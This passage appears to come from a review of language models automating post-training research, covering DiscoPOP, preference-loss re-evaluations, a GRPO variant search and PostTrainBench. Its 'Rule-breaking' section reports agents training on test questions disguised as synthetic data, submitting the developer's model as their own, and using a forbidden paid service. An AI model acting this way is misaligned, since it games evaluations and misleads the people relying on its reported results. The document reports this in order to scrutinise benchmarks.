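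Chen and colleagues could improve that comparison by running Petri on the models they have already trained from the 30 human ideas. On deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did as well as the winner, so the best human idea might also do as well.

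## Preference-training losses and post-training recipes found by language models

Language models had proposed alignment techniques before the studies of April and August 2026. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write new loss functions for preference training. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one answer as better. Chen and colleagues' agents also used it, mostly as DPO.

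### The DPO loss

DPO compares the model in training, π<sub>θ</sub>, with a frozen copy from before training, π<sub>ref</sub>. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the program calculates how much more likely training has made the answer:

$$r(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that a model replies to *x* with *y*. It then compares the better answer, *y<sub>w</sub>*, with the worse one, *y<sub>l</sub>*:

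$$\rho = \log r(y_w) - \log r(y_l)$$

If training has made the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, ρ is positive. The loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta\rho) = \log(1 + e^{-\beta\rho})$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that someone has to choose. At the start of training, ρ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. An answer's probability is the product of hundreds of word probabilities, so ρ can grow to 50 or more. With β at 0.05, the loss falls to 0.05 when ρ reaches 60. A larger β makes the loss level off sooner, which keeps the model closer to where it started.

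Other losses replace the log-sigmoid with a different function of βρ. SLiC, for example, uses max(0, 1 − βρ), so a pair has no effect on training once βρ reaches 1. Each change takes a line or two of code, so a language model can easily propose more.

### How GPT-4 found DiscoPOP

Lu and colleagues first showed GPT-4 the code and scores of four human-designed losses. GPT-4 then wrote a new loss and a short explanation. If the code passed some basic checks, the program used it to train a model with 7 billion parameters, which took half an hour on eight GPUs. The trained model answered MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and GPT-4 graded the answers out of 10. The program added the average grade to the conversation, and GPT-4 proposed the next loss.

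The researchers tried about 100 losses this way and listed seven that scored higher than DPO. They tested all seven on other tasks and picked one, which they called DiscoPOP:

$$\big(1 - \sigma(\beta\rho/\tau)\big)\log(1 + e^{-\beta\rho}) + \sigma(\beta\rho/\tau)\,e^{-\beta\rho}$$

with τ fixed at 0.05. It blends the DPO loss with an exponential one. The DPO part dominates when the model leans towards the worse answer, and the exponential part when it leans towards the better one.

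Oddly, with β at 0.05, the blended loss rises from 0.79 to 0.88 as ρ goes from −2.4 to 1.4. Training starts at ρ = 0, within this range, so the first steps push the model slightly towards the worse answers. Lu and colleagues noticed the bump and suggest that it might catch pairs with unreliable labels. It may also be an accident that did little harm.

### DiscoPOP's margin over DPO

| Test | DPO | DPO, Hugging Face's model | DiscoPOP |
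|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.89 | 7.81 | 7.92 |
| Chat, wins against GPT-4 (%) | 12.8 ± 0.7 | 14.7 ± 0.7 | 14.8 ± 0.7 |
| Chat, wins against the untrained model (%) | 63.3 ± 0.3 | 59.9 ± 0.4 | 65.2 ± 0.3 |
| Summaries, wins against human-preferred ones (%) | 88.3 ± 1.1 | – | 87.6 ± 1.1 |

The ± figures are standard errors. The two chat rows are scores from AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length. In that benchmark, a language model picks the better of two answers. "Untrained" means before preference training.

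DiscoPOP leads by 0.03 on MT-Bench, which averages 160 grades, so the lead amounts to four or five extra points in total. On AlpacaEval, it beats the researchers' own DPO model by about two points. That lead is two standard errors when the models are compared with GPT-4 and four when they are compared with the untrained model. DPO is slightly ahead on summaries.

The standard errors don't include noise from training, which the table suggests is large. Lu and colleagues trained their DPO model with the same recipe Hugging Face had used for the other one, but the two models differ by 3.5 points in the third row, nearly twice DiscoPOP's lead there.

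An even clearer example is GPT-4's first proposal in the published search log, which was DPO with a margin of 0.1 subtracted from ρ. Since β was 0.05, this changes βρ by 0.005 and the size of any pair's gradient by at most about 0.5%. The loss is practically the same as DPO, yet its score of 7.71 differed from DPO's by 0.18. That difference is six times DiscoPOP's lead on MT-Bench and twice the lead of the highest-scoring discovered loss.

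The search itself provides almost no evidence that any of the seven losses beats DPO. Even if repeat scores for the same loss had a standard deviation of only 0.05, the best of 100 losses exactly as good as DPO would score about 0.13 above its true value on average. The best loss GPT-4 found scored 0.09 above DPO. It then did clearly worse than DPO on AlpacaEval, winning 54% of comparisons with the untrained model, while DPO won 63%.

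The AlpacaEval results are better evidence because those scores didn't guide the search. But the scores did help the researchers choose which of the seven losses to name DiscoPOP, after they had seen which ones did well. The loss they chose had come sixth on MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval, four of the seven did worse than DPO when compared against the model before preference training.

### What GPT-4 learned from the scores

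The log also shows that GPT-4 misread some of its results. After the margin loss scored 7.71, GPT-4 wrote that this loss had beaten two of the human-designed losses, which had scored 7.88 and 7.84. Two proposals later, it wrote that a loss scoring 7.74 had slightly beaten DPO, which had scored 7.89. None of the first eight losses to get a score beat DPO.

One of those eight, labeled temperature scaling, divided βρ by 2, which is the same as running DPO with β at 0.025 instead of 0.05. GPT-4 could therefore retune β inside its proposals, while the DPO baseline kept a single value. But the comparison may also favor DPO, because the shared learning rate and β came from a recipe that Hugging Face had built for DPO.

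Lu and colleagues ran something close to a blind sampler, but only on a small image-classification task. When they withheld the scores of GPT-4's losses, it found worse losses and improved them less often. Neither of the 2026 studies ran a comparable test. Still, this result doesn't show that feedback helped with preference losses, where the scores are much noisier.

A proper test of DiscoPOP would take less compute than the original search, which used about 400 GPU-hours. If AlpacaEval scores vary between retraining runs with a standard deviation of two points, about 16 runs each of DiscoPOP and DPO would detect a real two-point lead 80% of the time. At four GPU-hours per run, these would take 128 GPU-hours, and trying 20 DPO settings first would add 80.

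Later work has mostly treated DiscoPOP as an example of automated discovery. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) criticises DiscoPOP for optimising the loss directly on the final task. The paper instead searches for a loss on simulated robots, then applies it to language models. It also suggests the two approaches could be combined.

### Human-designed losses after equal tuning

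Two re-evaluations of human-designed losses help show how plausible DiscoPOP's lead is, although neither includes DiscoPOP. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with seven other losses. They tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each loss and started every run from the same fine-tuned model.

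Two of the rival losses, ORPO and ASFT, originally had no β and combined preference training with ordinary fine-tuning in one stage. Separating the two stages raised ORPO's win rate on AlpacaEval from 14.8% to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. Adding and tuning β then improved ASFT by 8 points on the same test and by 43 points on summaries. Because such changes can have effects this large, a two-point lead for a new loss could easily come from an untuned baseline.

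With a 3-billion-parameter model, seven of the eight losses won between 90% and 93% of comparisons on summaries after tuning. Chat results for a model of the same size were also too close to tell the losses apart.

On an 8-billion-parameter model, the one remaining difference was between pairwise and pointwise losses. DPO and three others are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the gap between the two answers. The other four are pointwise and push the better answer up and the worse one down separately. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult chat prompts, the pairwise losses won 19.0% to 21.5% of comparisons and the pointwise ones won 13.5% to 17.3%. If the type of loss made no difference, the four pairwise losses would take the top four places only once in 70 tries. The same split appeared on a 7-billion-parameter model from another family.

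Gorbatovski and colleagues think pointwise losses waste effort on pairs the model already ranks correctly. DiscoPOP is pairwise because it depends only on ρ, so we would expect it to perform similarly to DPO.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested more losses but tuned them less. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each of 20 losses, using default settings, and measured its accuracy on school mathematics problems. None of the other 19 losses beat DPO by a statistically significant margin after correction for multiple comparisons.

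Li concludes that changing the loss makes a negligible difference, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. The top alternative, ORPO, averaged 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%. With five seeds, noisy runs and a strict significance threshold, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about seven points or more. Because of a bug, 12 of the 20 losses also ended training with the same loss value whatever the seed, so their five runs were not proper repeats.

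The same study shows why a loss needs testing on more than one model. SimPO, one of the pairwise losses, came last of the 20 on the small model, 11.5 points below DPO. At 7 billion parameters, it was the best of the five methods Li ran, scoring 85.8% to DPO's 83.9%. SimPO also did well in Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison, which used settings tuned for it.

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik and Golebiowski (2026) trained models of several sizes over a dense grid of settings and concluded that DPO needs to be retuned for each model, dataset and goal. They also found that the settings with the lowest validation loss often did not score best on benchmarks, so a tuner should choose settings by their benchmark scores, measured on questions separate from those in the final test.

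### A newer search on reinforcement learning

Agents have since worked on more complicated training methods. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to each problem and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. Their system used Gemini 3 Pro to propose changes, write the code and record its interpretation of each result. It tried 63 variants on a small mathematics model, and the best raised the weighted average score on six tests from 47.8 to 52.5.

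Most of that gain comes from five problems on the 2025 AIME. The number of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 tries rose from 8 to 13, or from 26.7% to 43.3%. This test has a weight of 0.2, so it accounts for 3.3 of the 4.6 points gained. Among the three largest tests, accuracy rose by 1.2 points on one and fell very slightly on the other two.

Xia and colleagues label these results as held-out, but the search used the same weighted average to decide which variants to build on. They also kept the learning rate and other settings fixed, so GRPO was tried in one configuration, while the search made 63 attempts to beat it. The new variant may well be better than GRPO, which could be tested by tuning GRPO on the same budget and scoring both on a later year's competition.

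### PostTrainBench

PostTrainBench, a benchmark by Rank and colleagues, gives agents a much broader task than writing a loss. Each agent gets a base model (one trained only to predict text), a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one GPU, but no starter code or training data. Four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters are each paired with seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science, programming, function calling (writing correct commands for software tools), creative writing and health advice.

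The overall score gives more weight to benchmarks where the developers' own training produced smaller gains. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent in the March 2026 results. The last column below leaves out function calling and rescales the other weights.

| Model | All seven benchmarks | Without function calling |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Base models with examples in the prompt | 18.1 | 19.4 |
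| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 ± 1.8 | 18.9 |
| Developers' own instruction-tuned models | 51.1 | 48.4 |

Opus 4.6 tripled the base models' score by training them, but putting a few examples in the prompt more than doubled the original score without any training. Base models often give the right answer in the wrong format, which examples can fix. Outside function calling, the best agent's ten hours of training did no better than prompting. On function calling, training scored 75.9% and prompting scored 1.7%.

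In a few cases, models trained by agents beat the developers' own versions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a Gemma model to 89% on function calling, where Google's version scored 67%. As Rank and colleagues point out, Google was building a general assistant, while the agent only had to do well on one test. In another of their examples, the agent's model scored 33% on science questions and the developer's scored 31%. That difference is within the noise for a test with 448 questions, especially since the 33% was the best of many attempts.

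Newer agents have closed much of the gap. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports results for three of the four base models, including Qwen3-4B, whose scores are below.

| Agent | Score on Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | 19.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5 |
| Developer's instruction-tuned model | 44.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap between the base model and the developer's version, compared with 36% for Opus 4.6 across all four models. Without function calling, GPT-5.6 Sol still averages about 32, well above what prompting had achieved on the four models in March, so function calling doesn't explain the result. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the developer's model on function calling, as Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 did on health advice. Scores on creative writing and competition mathematics remained well below the developer's.

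*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several other projects that raised scores on PostTrainBench by adding structure to the agents' work, such as a tree of alternative datasets or a fixed sequence of planning, training and evaluation. The comparison with ShinkaEvolve is a reason to check these gains against the same language model using the same number of tokens without the added structure.

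### Rule-breaking on PostTrainBench

The rules forbid training on test questions, changing the scoring code, and starting from any other model. The benchmark's language-model judge flagged 23 runs from a group of newly added agents for training on test material, including some where the agent had presented test questions as its own synthetic examples. One agent failed to train a working model and submitted the developer's version instead. Another used a paid service to generate training data after noting earlier in the session that this was forbidden.

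Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. Capability may be one cause, but it probably isn't the only one, because these two agents had similar scores and very different records.

A run that the judge flags for cheating gets the base model's score, which lowers the agent's average. Undetected cheating raises the average, and the judge can also flag honest runs by mistake. The function-calling results need particular care because GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on a public file that was labelled as training data but contained the test.

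### DiscoPOP and PostTrainBench on the eight requirements

| Requirement | DiscoPOP | PostTrainBench, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Blind sampler and standard technique | Compared with DPO and other losses; hid the scores from GPT-4 only on an image task | Compared with prompting and the developers' models, but not with a standard recipe |
| 2. Matched budgets | No, about 100 new losses against a few old ones | Equal time limits for agents, far more computing for developers |
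| 3. Equal tuning | No, one shared set of settings | No tuned recipe to compare with |
| 4. Fresh seeds and repeated searches | No fresh training seeds reported | Three full runs for the leading agents |
| 5. Untouched test set | Partly, since other tasks helped to pick the winner | No, agents could score their models on the target benchmark |
| 6. Transfer | Yes, to summaries and film reviews, with mixed results | Four models, but a separate recipe for each |
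| 7. Side effects | Only a measure of how far the model had moved, on film reviews | Not measured |
| 8. Record of every attempt | Code and the log of one search | Analysis of the agents' scripts and an audit for cheating |

PostTrainBench lacks a comparison with a simple, automatically tuned recipe, but one would be easy to add. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning and spent most of its effort on data and settings. A person could write one ordinary fine-tuning recipe with public data for each benchmark, and an automatic tuner could adjust it for the same ten hours the agents had. Rank and colleagues put the computing cost of all 28 combinations at no more than about $840. The recipe would probably beat the March agents on some benchmarks, since their models did no better than prompting on most of them, but GPT-5.6 Sol would be much harder to beat.
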